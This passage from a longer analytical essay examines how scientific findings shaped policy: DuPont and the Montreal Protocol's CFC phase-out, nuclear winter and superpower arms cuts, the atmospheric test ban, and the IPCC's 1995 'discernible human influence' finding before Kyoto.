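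A second explanation is that DuPont expected regulation. In 1986 the company had called for worldwide limits on CFCs, which made sense for a firm that feared American rules would not apply to its foreign competitors. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that the threat of domestic regulation, DuPont's economic interests and the political impact of the ozone hole all helped shape its strategy. But the threat of regulation already existed on 4 March, when Heckert refused. The panel's findings may have made strict rules look more likely. If so, they influenced DuPont partly by changing what it expected Congress to do.

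The third explanation is profit. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that an international agreement offered DuPont a new and potentially more lucrative market. UNEP expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs at first. But DuPont was not ready to collect those profits in 1988. *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that company officials put alternatives for the main uses at least five years away. DuPont also had competitors, including Japanese firms. Nor can profit explain why the company refused on 4 March and agreed on 24 March, since its commercial position was much the same on both dates.

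DuPont's later behaviour helps to separate these motives. In January 1990 it testified that moving the phase-out to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that cites a congressional committee report. A company interested only in selling substitutes might have welcomed an early ban, provided its substitutes were ready in time. In October 1991 UNEP and WMO reported that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, and DuPont set 1996 as its own date for ending CFC production, according to *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

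Both times, the company changed course soon after a new finding, so the evidence best explains the timing. The prospect of substitutes probably explains why it accepted the evidence instead of disputing it as it had in the 1970s. A producer with nothing else to sell would have had a strong reason to challenge the panel's figures.

### How did the evidence become law?

States usually tighten a treaty by negotiating a new one, which binds only those that ratify it. The Montreal negotiators made tightening easier by requiring governments, under Article 6, to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each review. Officials set up panels on science, environmental effects, technology and economics in October 1988, before the Protocol had entered into force. The science panel's report involved 136 scientists from 25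 countries and drew on a study of CFC substitutes that fifteen CFC producers had sponsored.

Under Article 2, governments could also "adjust" the schedule for any chemical already in the treaty. If they tried and failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide, provided it represented at least half of the members' total consumption. An adjustment bound every member, including any that voted against it, and normally took effect six months after notification. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it.

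Many governments had changed their positions before the July 1989 synthesis. That March the European Community and the United States agreed on faster cuts, while developing countries objected to the cost of substitutes and to the scientific uncertainty, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. In May, governments meeting in Helsinki declared that they would stop using the CFCs covered by the treaty by 2000 at the latest. The synthesis cannot have caused these decisions, although the Trends Panel may have. The synthesis is more likely to have influenced the decision to add other chemicals. UNEP calculated that a CFC phase-out without controls on methyl chloroform would leave about 6 parts per billion of chlorine in 2050, twice the 1989 level. Phasing out both solvents too would reduce this to about 3.5.

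In London in June 1990, governments used both procedures. They adjusted the limits to phase out the original CFCs and halons by 2000, except for essential uses of halons. They amended the treaty to also phase out carbon tetrachloride by 2000 and methyl chloroform by 2005, and to create the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries pay for the change. The adjustments took effect in March 1991, but the amendment did not enter into force until August 1992 because too few countries had ratified it before then.

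At Copenhagen in November 1992, governments brought forward the end of CFCs to 1996 and of halons to 1994. DuPont, the largest producer, had announced a year earlier that it could meet the same two dates. Governments also moved the deadlines for both solvents to 1996 and, by amendment, added controls on HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide.

Critics later blamed the faster schedule on publicity around a NASA press release from early 1992, which warned of possible severe ozone loss in the north. The expected Arctic hole did not appear. According to the American Institute of Physics, Watson replied in 1995 that the press release was not in error and that a media event was unlikely to sway the international scientific community. But politicians and officials had set the dates, so his reply doesn't answer the charge. A better answer is that the UNEP and WMO findings of October 1991 came before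 the press release, and the head of the EPA was already talking about earlier dates when those findings appeared.

Once governments wanted stricter limits, the treaty gave them a scheduled meeting, an agreed summary of the evidence and a way to change the rules without waiting for ratification. These procedures could not have made reluctant governments agree.

### CFC-11 and the recovery of the ozone layer

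In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed by about half since 2012. Emissions of the chemical, one of the first the treaty controlled, had risen by about a quarter, although countries were reporting almost no production. The following year Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Chinese authorities inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back close to their earlier level.

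Governments needed no new limit this time, because making CFC-11 for such uses was already illegal. The measurements exposed illegal production that official reports had missed, but scientists were lucky to have stations downwind of the source. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, governments acknowledged gaps in the monitoring network but could not agree on how to run new stations, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. They also discussed a similar mismatch between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas.

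Another problem is that the treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other chemicals, on the assumption that only about 0.5 per cent of the amount produced escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that continuing industrial emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

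The ozone layer is still recovering. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. An ABC report, which The Pulse of NH published as *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), put the Antarctic recovery in the 2070s. According to NOAA's page on the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the new assessment's executive summary is already available and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

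The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to this trend. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026) attributed to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their peak.

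## Did nuclear winter change how the superpowers ranked nuclear war?

In 1983, five American scientists calculated that a nuclear war could darken and chill much of the planet for months, an effect they called nuclear winter. Nobody could measure it as British scientists measured the ozone layer, because it would occur only after a nuclear war. One of the five, the astronomer Carl Sagan, still thought the calculation gave the United States and the Soviet Union reason to scrap more than nine tenths of their nuclear weapons.

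### From burning cities to failed harvests

The work grew out of research on volcanoes. Sagan (1983) recalled in the Sunday magazine *Parade* that he and two NASA scientists, James Pollack and Brian Toon, had calculated how much the dust from large eruptions should cool the earth. Their answers, generally a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements. They then turned to nuclear war, working with Thomas Ackerman and with Richard Turco, who had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for years. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks had drawn attention to the smoke from fires, which earlier studies had neglected.

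A bomb that explodes over a city sets fire to buildings, fuel and plastics, which give off sooty smoke. Rain soon washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere, but in a firestorm, a fire so intense that winds blow into it from every side, the rising air can carry soot up to the stratosphere, where there is hardly any rain. Sunlight warms the soot, which makes it rise further, and winds spread it around the hemisphere. The ground beneath receives less light and cools. Explosions at ground level, which an attacker would use against missile silos, add fine dust.

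Crops are sensitive to much smaller temperature changes than the five scientists predicted. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 cooled the world by about 1°C, and hard freezes the following year made 1816 known as the year without a summer. Sagan wrote in his *Foreign Affairs* essay *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* that a drop of 1°C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada and that 12 to 15°C would end wheat and corn production in the United States.

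The five scientists published *Nuclear winter* in *Science* in December 1983. They used their model to simulate several dozen hypothetical wars, and Sagan's essay described five of them.

| Imagined war | Megatons | Explosions | Share of yield on cities and industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, military targets and cities | 5,000 | 10,400 | 20% |
| Military targets only, no fires at all | 3,000 | 2,250 | 0% |
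| The centres of 100 cities | 100 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Military targets only, adverse assumptions | 5,000 | 700 | 0% |
| Military targets and cities, adverse assumptions | 10,000 | 16,160 | 15% |

In the baseline war, temperatures on land fell to about −20°C within about a month, and daylight dropped to a few per cent of normal. The attack on 100 cities also produced months of freezing temperatures, though it used less than 1 per cent of the explosive power in the world's strategic arsenals. Decades of nuclear tests had caused no such cooling, but Sagan pointed out that the tests had taken place years apart over desert, tundra and coral, and had set no fires.

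The model was crude. It represented the atmosphere in one dimension, as a single column of air, so it had no winds or coastlines and could not show the oceans warming nearby land. It also spread the smoke evenly over the hemisphere from the start, though real smoke would take weeks to disperse. Sagan acknowledged the first problem and guessed that circulation might reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent, for instance from 40°C to 30°C, which he still considered catastrophic.

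### An attacker that destroys itself

Sagan thought the climate would hold up until explosions passed a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, and then deteriorate quickly. The two superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads, those meant for the enemy's homeland.

Sagan applied the threshold for nuclear winter to the attack that strategists feared most, a surprise strike on the other side's missiles. The United States had about 1,050 land-based strategic missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400, as well as bomber bases and command posts. An attacker would need two or three warheads for each target, a total of between 2,200 and 4,500, which was around the threshold or well over it. The cold would reach the attacking country within days, even if its victim never fired back. Sagan called such a strike "tantamount to national suicide".

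If governments believed this, they would have much less reason to keep large arsenals. Each side built more weapons partly so that enough would survive a surprise attack to punish the attacker. *Really Cold War*, a Harvard Crimson article on a lecture Sagan gave at Harvard, concluded that surviving and retaliating were no longer necessary. In terms of the earlier games, disarmament would look more like an assurance game, since a state that reduced its arsenal would have less to fear from a rival that did not.

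Sagan saw that governments might draw other lessons. They could build small, accurate warheads that burrow into the ground before exploding and so start few fires. An attacker could use thousands of these without harming its own climate, so he called them "the perfect post-TTAPS first-strike weapon" (TTAPS comes from the initials of the study's five authors). A state might also move its missiles into cities and forests so that attacking them would cause a nuclear winter.

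Sagan's own figures weakened the argument. He put the threshold for nuclear winter at a few hundred explosions if the bombs fell on cities, but at 2,000 to 3,000 large ones if they fell on silos. An attacker trying to disarm its enemy would aim mostly at silos, many of which stood among farmland and brush. The best-supported part of the theory, the smoke from cities, therefore applied mainly to a war in which the victim struck back, which both governments already dreaded.

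### What the Pentagon and other scientists made of it

A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported in December 1984 that there was "a clear possibility" of severe cooling over much of the northern temperate zone, unless several uncertain quantities were near the mild end of their ranges. Congress had meanwhile ordered the Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, to assess the evidence and say what it meant for nuclear policy. His report, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985), accepted the basic mechanism but denied that anyone could yet predict the size or duration of the cooling "even in gross terms".

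Weinberger's best evidence concerned the weak point in Sagan's argument. Two researchers working for the Pentagon, Small and Bush, had studied 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities, using the vegetation and monthly weather at each. They found that the fires would produce less smoke than the 1983 study had assumed, by a factor of more than 30 in July and almost 300 in January. Weinberger presented this only as an unresolved discrepancy, but if Small and Bush were right, an attack confined to silos might do the attacker little harm. The amount of fine dust was also uncertain by about a factor of ten.

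Early results from three-dimensional models suggested that cooling would spread more easily in summer than in winter. A government that believed those results might conclude that it could strike safely in winter.

Weinberger found no reason to change policy. He argued that nuclear winter strengthened the case for three things he had supported before he heard of it: deterrence, replacing old weapons with more accurate ones of lower yield, and the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles. In his report, he also rejected the idea that fear of the cooling would restrain Soviet leaders. He wrote that the United States could not be confident they would expect severe cooling from every attack it needed to deter.

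The most damaging revision came from climate scientists who had taken the theory seriously from the beginning. In *Nuclear winter reappraised*, Thompson and Schneider (1986) used a three-dimensional model with oceans and moving smoke. They found a smaller and shorter cooling, closer to autumn than to winter, and now thought human extinction very unlikely. They also doubted that there was a sharp threshold. Without one, a government could not know at what point an attack became suicidal, and Sagan's proposed ceiling on arsenals lost much of its basis. Thompson and Schneider still considered the effects on farming serious, including in countries far from the war.

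In their 1990 reappraisal, *Climate and Smoke*, Turco, Toon and colleagues described the 1983 figures as first-order estimates. Other models from the early 1990s still showed land cooling by an average of 10 to 20°C after a large war, easily enough to ruin harvests.

### Why a worse war need not change the choice

Both superpowers presumably ranked all-out nuclear war last before 1983, and learning that the last outcome is worse than they thought does not change the order. It may not make a government more cautious in a crisis either. Suppose a government values peace at 0, an all-out war at −100, and a surprise attack that the other side fails to answer at −10. If it thinks a surprise attack has an even chance of going unanswered, the value of attacking averages −55. If it waits, the other side may start an all-out war, so waiting is better as long as the government thinks the chance of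 that is below 55 per cent.

Now suppose that scientists show all-out war to be twice as bad, at −200, but that an unanswered attack still costs 10. Attacking is now worth −105, and the government should attack once it puts the chance of an enemy strike above 52.5 per cent. The worse war has made it slightly readier to strike, because both choices can end in the same disaster and the difference between them depends almost entirely on the odds. (The government would, however, have more reason to avoid such a crisis in the first place.)

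If an unanswered attack also brings a loss of 200, attacking now guarantees the worst outcome, and waiting is better unless war is already certain. So Sagan's claim about the unanswered first strike was the part of the 1983 work that could have changed a government's choice, and later research undermined that part most.

An American official who accepted the prediction of nuclear winter would feel safer only if Soviet planners accepted it too. Sagan thought joint work by American and Soviet scientists would solve this, because both governments would hear the same result. Weinberger complained that Soviet researchers had merely run American worst-case assumptions through an old American model and showed no sign of treating the subject as anything but propaganda. He had an interest in saying so, and the use of a borrowed model does not prove that Soviet leaders disbelieved its results. But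 Leon Goure, an American political scientist, also told Congress in 1984 that there was no public sign that the prediction had affected Soviet strategy or civil defence.

### Did anyone change position?

In the United States, most people in the debate saw nuclear winter as support for what they already wanted. *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, a 1991 review by Rueter and Kalil, found that hawks used the theory to argue for limited nuclear strikes, new weapons and missile defence, while doves used it to argue for arms control or disarmament. Only a group that Rueter and Kalil called the "pragmatic Center" responded more flexibly. The George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that supported missile defence, attacked the science itself.

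Reagan took nuclear winter seriously enough to mention it to the *New York Times* in February 1985, when he compared a nuclear war with a volcanic eruption that had caused a year without a summer. But he too used it as an argument for his missile shield.

Historians have tended to treat nuclear winter as a political campaign with little effect. A minority view is that it influenced the American debate, despite the quarrels over the science, and resonated in the Soviet Union as well. The best testimony for its influence on Soviet policy comes from Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985. In an interview in 2000 he said that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. He was in a position to know, but he was speaking years later about treaties for which he was famous, and he did not say which decision the models had changed.

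In 1987 the superpowers agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range land-based missiles, and in 1991 they signed START, which cut their long-range weapons. The American position on both treaties predated the 1983 nuclear winter study. Reagan had proposed abolishing the longer-range intermediate missiles in 1981, and before the study appeared his government had also proposed cutting each side's ballistic missile warheads by about a third. The change came mainly from Moscow, where Gorbachev had reasons other than nuclear winter. Military spending was a heavy burden on a weak economy, he wanted better relations with the West, and the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident gave his government direct experience of radioactive contamination.

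The terms of the treaties are stronger evidence than anyone's recollections. START allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, or 12,000 between them, many times Sagan's threshold for nuclear winter. Governments that feared crossing that threshold would hardly have settled for limits so far above it. The 1987 INF Treaty removed a whole class of missiles but only a small share of the warheads.

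*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, found "no definitive evidence" that nuclear winter had much effect on the arms cuts. Nuclear winter may still have had a small effect, for example by giving Gorbachev an argument to use against his own generals, but nobody has produced a document that shows this.

### Fallout and the test ban

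A treaty did follow an earlier scientific warning about nuclear weapons. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 of its crew fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. Within weeks of the test the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

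Fallout also reached people who lived far from test sites. One of its products, strontium-90, behaves like calcium, so it passes from grass into cows' milk and then into children's bones and teeth. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis began asking parents to send in their children's milk teeth. In 1961 they reported in *Science* that the teeth contained more strontium-90 as testing increased. Almost no strontium-90 occurs naturally, so the increase must have come from nuclear explosions.

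In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. These tests produced harmful fallout that scientists could measure and trace to its source, and that American parents could find in their own children. Each superpower could protect its own population by ending these tests, whatever the other did. Each would also give up relatively little, because both could go on testing underground, as they did for almost thirty years.

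The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the obvious rival explanation, because it brought the superpowers close to war ten months before they signed. The timing of the offers helps separate the two causes. The three powers had stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. That September the American president and the British prime minister offered to ban atmospheric tests without inspections, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused. In August 1962 the American and British governments proposed a draft treaty much like the eventual one, and Soviet negotiators rejected that as well. Khrushchev accepted a ban of this kind only in July 1963, after the crisis.

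Concern about fallout had helped bring the Western governments to this position before the Cuban missile crisis, but it had not persuaded Khrushchev. The crisis better explains his change of mind, although his quarrel with China probably contributed by giving him another reason to seek an understanding with Washington. The treaty's narrow scope also has two explanations. It banned the tests that spread fallout, but these were also the tests that each side could detect from a distance. A ban on underground tests would have required inspections, and the two governments could not agree on how many.

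### The countries outside the war

Governments that did not expect to fight in a nuclear war had the most reason to rethink it after the 1983 nuclear winter study. Before the study, they might have feared losing trade and food imports. Sagan then warned that India, Brazil, Nigeria or Saudi Arabia could collapse "without a single bomb being dropped on their territories". An early Soviet simulation, which he considered very crude, showed temperatures 15 to 40°C lower across a region that included India, Pakistan and western China.

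Such a finding makes a superpower treaty far more valuable to India but gives India nothing to offer in return. India had no large arsenal to cut and no part in the superpowers' missile talks. Sagan hoped only that pressure from countries like India "could be at least marginally significant". China, by contrast, had nuclear weapons. Sagan considered its arsenal, like those of Britain and France, significant relative to his threshold, and he wrote that deep cuts by the superpowers would require all three to act as well.

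Research on nuclear winter almost stopped after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock and others modelled a war between India and Pakistan. They found that it could cool the world by about 1.25°C for years and reduce rain and snow by 10 per cent. Later studies estimated the losses to rice in China and to maize and soybeans in the American Midwest, although neither China nor the United States would be fighting in such a war.

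In 2022 Lili Xia and Robock, of Rutgers University, and their colleagues combined models of crops, fisheries and livestock to estimate how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They calculated that more than 2 billion could die after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Most of the deaths would be in countries that had taken no part in the war.

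The famine figures depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which was an assumption in the famine study and is now the main dispute in the field. In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, simulated the fires of an India–Pakistan war in detail and found no nuclear winter. Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the simulated fire was unlike the mass fires to expect in crowded South Asian cities. The two groups disagree about how much fuel there is in each square kilometre and whether the fires would merge into firestorms. Without firestorms, most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it.

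Researchers at the Livermore laboratory, which also designs nuclear weapons, then ran their own simulation. The smoke rose higher than in the Los Alamos study and cooled the climate more, but the cooling ended sooner than Robock's group expected. Scouras and colleagues concluded that scientists had not settled the question and called for surveys of what would burn in likely target cities.

In 2024 Scouras and colleagues found no public sign that any nuclear-armed government, including India's and Pakistan's, was interested in nuclear winter, although Congress had ordered a new study from the US National Academies. In that study, published in 2025, the Academies examined each step from the explosions to the effects on food supplies. They called for better models and data because the uncertainties were still too large for a single reliable forecast.

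States without nuclear weapons have pressed the issue harder. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly approved a proposal, led by Ireland and New Zealand, for a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war. Britain, France and Russia voted against it. The panel is due to report in 2027.

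## What did the IPCC's 1995 finding change on the way to Kyoto?

In November 1995 scientists and government delegates meeting in Madrid agreed to state that "the balance of evidence suggests that there is a discernible human influence on global ..." Two years later, at Kyoto, industrialised countries accepted binding limits on greenhouse gases. *Nature* introduced *Madrid 1995* (2008), a memoir by Houghton, the British scientist who chaired the session, by describing Madrid as the meeting "without which there would be no Kyoto Protocol".

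The IPCC's 1995 finding probably did not prompt the talks that led to Kyoto, because governments had already agreed to hold them. The 1992 climate convention had asked industrialised countries only to aim at returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. In April 1995, seven months before the IPCC agreed its finding in Madrid, the convention's members met in Berlin and decided that this was not enough. Their decision, the Berlin Mandate, opened talks on a protocol or similar instrument, to be ready in 1997, with objectives for cutting emissions by dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020. It promised developing countries that they would face no new commitments. The only full scientific assessment governments had was from 1990, and IPCC (2007) later acknowledged that it contained little observational evidence of a human effect on the climate, so they began negotiating on the basis of a prediction,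 as they had with ozone.

### How governments approve a summary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which WMO and UNEP founded in 1988, does no research of its own. Every few years its member governments ask hundreds of scientists to review the published work. The scientists write long reports, each with a short Summary for Policymakers. According to the IPCC (2024), governments "accept" a full report by agreeing that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without going through it line by line. They "approve" the summary line by line, with the scientists in the room to make sure that each change is consistent with the full report.

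Approval requires consensus, so a single delegation can hold up a sentence. The historian Spencer Weart writes in his article *Madrid 1995* that this rule "looked like a design for inaction, and perhaps was meant to be". The wording tends to move towards what the most reluctant government will accept. But no government can easily disown the result, and De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, credit the procedure with giving states a sense of ownership over the summaries.

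### Looking for a fingerprint

By 1995 thermometers showed that the earth's surface had warmed by roughly half a degree in a century. Scientists could not tell the cause from that figure, because the climate also varies naturally and a brighter sun could produce the same average. So they compared the pattern of warming with the patterns that different causes would produce. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Sulphate aerosols, tiny particles that form when people burn coal and oil, reflect sunlight and reduce the warming, mostly around the industrial regions of the northern hemisphere.

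Researchers ran a climate model with rising greenhouse gases and aerosols and mapped the temperature changes it produced. Climate scientists call this predicted pattern a fingerprint, and it can vary with latitude, longitude, height and season (IPCC, 2007). The researchers then measured how closely observed changes matched the fingerprint, and whether the match improved over the decades. Finally, they ran the model for centuries without added pollution to see how often natural variation alone would produce as good a match. If it rarely did, natural variation was a poor explanation for the observed match.

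Specialists had reached the Madrid conclusion some months before the delegates did. MacCracken's *Climate Change*, published in *Nature* in August 1995, reported on a July symposium whose message was that the pattern of warming strongly suggested an influence from greenhouse gases and sulphate aerosols.

A scientist who worked on the 1995 report listed weaknesses in its case for human influence in a talk, *Revisiting the IPCC's "Discernible Human Influence" Finding* (2020). There were few fingerprint studies, and critics objected that they concentrated on surface temperature. Researchers had only rough estimates of errors in the climate records and of natural climate variability, and they took the latter largely from the models themselves. Ozone loss also cools the stratosphere, so cooling there was not a clear sign of carbon dioxide's influence. Later research dealt with most of these objections,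 and scientists have since found human fingerprints from the stratosphere to the deep ocean.

The same assessment also lowered its best estimate of warming between 1990 and 2100 to about 2°C, roughly a third less than the IPCC had projected in 1990, partly because scientists now counted the cooling effect of aerosols. In the earlier example of attribution, *b* was 3 before anyone had proved the cause. Suppose the Madrid finding raised the chance that the pollution was responsible from 0.5 to 0.75, while the lower forecast cut the harm from 12 to 8. Then *b* is still 3. Damage does not shrink in proportion to warming, but a government could have read the whole report carefully and still valued a treaty about as much as before.

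### One sentence in Madrid

The delegates had three days. They argued over the summary because few people would ever read the full reports, which about 400 scientists had drafted and 500 more had reviewed. According to Weart, many fossil fuel industry lobbyists attended, and the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations openly took up their objections.

Delegates argued over three words in the key sentence. They considered saying that the "weight" or the "preponderance" of evidence pointed to a human influence, and settled on "balance", which the Saudis preferred because it was weaker. They replaced "indicates" and "demonstrates" with "suggests". They could not agree on an adjective for the influence. The first draft had "appreciable", and they also considered "significant" and "identifiable". The argument continued past the scheduled end of the meeting and after the interpreters had gone home. Shortly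 before the building closed for the night, the IPCC's chairman, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, proposed "discernible", a word the British delegate had mentioned to him. The delegates applauded and the Saudis did not object.

"Discernible" means only that an influence can be detected, whereas "significant" and "appreciable" imply that it is fairly large, so a government could approve the final sentence without conceding that the warming was serious. But two governments that stood to lose heavily from climate policy had tried for three days to weaken the sentence and had then let it pass, which made it harder for anyone else to dismiss it as the opinion of a few activists. In the week of the meeting, The Independent's *Our role in global warming* described the sentence as one step beyond the earlier wording, that the observed warming was "not inconsistent" with human influence.

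### A conference that could only take note

The governments that had agreed on what the science showed could not agree on what to do with it. In February 1996 the convention's scientific advisory body began trying to draw conclusions from the IPCC report for the talks. Oil producers and other developing countries blocked this, according to the *Summary report, 8–19 July 1996* (1996) in Earth Negotiations Bulletin, IISD's running record of UN environmental talks. The body ended its February session by listing points of contention, and resumed the argument in July at the convention's second conference, in Geneva.

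More than twenty delegations, including the European Union, the United States, Japan and many small island states, endorsed the report as a basis for urgent action. Saudi Arabia, Oman, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Venezuela, Iran, Nigeria and Australia said it was too early to make recommendations. Russia complained that the scientists had not identified a permissible level of human impact. Iran claimed the report confirmed that nobody could link greenhouse gases to climate change. The advisory body sent the conference two alternative paragraphs, one for each camp, and the president had both deleted. The Marshall Islands called the outcome a "victory for the minority".

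Oil exporters had reason to resist a treaty however strong the science was. Most governments benefit when other countries burn less fossil fuel, but oil exporters lose customers. The stronger the case for a treaty became, the worse their prospects looked. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, told the conference that the IPCC had broken its rules by implying a scientific consensus. It then asked for full compensation for any economic damage from climate measures, a demand that did not depend on the evidence.

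Ministers who wanted to go further wrote their own text, the UNFCCC's *Ministerial Declaration* (1996), which became known as the Geneva Declaration. In it they quoted the Madrid sentence, endorsed the whole assessment and told their negotiators to speed up work on a protocol. The Berlin Mandate had called for numerical objectives, and the ministers now asked for "quantified legally-binding objectives" and "significant overall reductions", with the same example dates of 2005, 2010 and 2020. They also wrote that a continued rise in greenhouse gases would lead to dangerous interference with the climate, which was a political judgement about how much harm to accept.

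The conference did not adopt the declaration. Saudi Arabia read out a formal objection for itself and thirteen other countries, including Russia, and Australia would not associate itself with the language on targets. Members had never agreed on a voting rule, so they could decide only by consensus. The president instead asked the conference to "take note" of the declaration and attach it to the meeting's report. The climate convention had no equivalent of the ozone treaty's adjustment procedure, which let a majority override objectors.

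### The American move

The largest change at Geneva came from the United States. On 17 July the Under Secretary of State, Timothy Wirth, announced that his government now wanted a "realistic, verifiable and binding medium-term target". He also endorsed the IPCC's findings and dismissed critics who had taken no part in its work. The ministers' declaration followed his speech closely. Some observers expected that countries that had relied on American opposition to avoid binding limits would now have to accept them too.

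The new position was less demanding than the word "binding" suggests. Morrissey (1996), in *Global Climate Change*, a report for Congress, records that Wirth rejected the faster cuts proposed by the European Union and the small island states, as well as common policies such as energy taxes or fuel-economy standards. Countries would choose their own methods and could trade emission permits. Wirth's colleague Eileen Claussen confirmed that the United States would miss its existing voluntary goal for 2000, which amounted to abandoning it, as Raghavan (1996) noted in *US U-Turn on Climate Change*. The detailed American proposal that December gave no figure for the binding target and set no deadline before 2010, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *EDF Offers Mixed Review of Administration Climate Plan* (1996).

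### The Senate's conditions

Many members of Congress disliked the Berlin Mandate because it exempted developing countries, and Morrissey was already reporting fears for American competitiveness in October 1996. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It said the United States should not sign any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that lacked scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period as developed ones.

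A senator could vote for this without doubting the science. Suppose there are three equal blocs: the United States, the other industrialised countries and the developing countries. Restraint costs each bloc 4, as before, and each bloc's restraint is worth 1.5 to every bloc. If all three restrain themselves, each gains 4.5, or 0.5 after costs. If only the two rich blocs do, each gains 3 and ends up 1 worse off. Anyone who believes these figures wants a treaty that binds everybody, but would rather have no treaty than one that binds only the rich. A treaty among the rich becomes worthwhile only when the benefit of each bloc's restraint passes 2, a third higher than 1.5. The IPCC's cautious sentence left open the size of the human influence, so it was unlikely to raise many people's estimates by that much.

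It is less clear whether the senators ranked the outcomes this way. A State Department paper of July 1997, in declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2015), a research group in Washington, suggested that industry lobbies had raised the question of developing countries as a "red herring" to derail the talks. Senators who wanted a wider treaty and senators who wanted none could both support the resolution, so the unanimous vote does not show how many of each there were. But the objection had some basis, because American officials expected developing countries to produce most greenhouse gas emissions within fifteen years, and China was already the second largest emitter.

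To try to satisfy the Senate, the American government asked for a way for developing countries to accept binding targets by 2005. China, India and Brazil replied that rich countries had caused the problem and should act first. Most other governments, including those of the European Union, thought the American request went beyond the Berlin Mandate or would endanger the talks. Seven months before the IPCC agreed its finding in Madrid, governments had already decided which countries would be exempt, and the finding gave neither side a reason to change its position.

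### Kyoto without the United States

Delegates adopted the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997. It required industrialised countries to cut their combined emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. Each had its own limit, which for the United States was a 7 per cent cut. Countries could meet part of their targets by trading permits or paying for reductions abroad, as the United States had wanted. Developing countries had no targets.

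The protocol therefore did not meet the Senate's first condition when delegates adopted it. Clinton's advisers had foreseen this, and in September they had proposed reaching an agreement among industrialised countries first and withholding it from the Senate until the main developing countries had also made commitments. The United States signed the protocol in November 1998, but the main developing countries never made those commitments, and neither Clinton nor his successor, George W. Bush, sent it to the Senate.

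### What moved the Clinton administration?

American officials already wanted binding limits in 1993, before the Madrid finding, which suggests that the finding did not change the American payoffs. A policy review from about February of that year, at the start of Clinton's presidency, argued for "firm and binding" targets, which the previous administration had refused. The review took it as given that greenhouse gases would change the climate and listed the open questions as "how much, how fast and with what effect for specific regions". The 1995 finding did not answer these questions. Bolin conceded at Geneva that uncertainty about regional changes made it hard for any country to judge the threat to itself, and so to settle its negotiating position (the IPCC's *Summary of the opening statement at UNFCCC COP-2, Geneva July 1996* (1996)).

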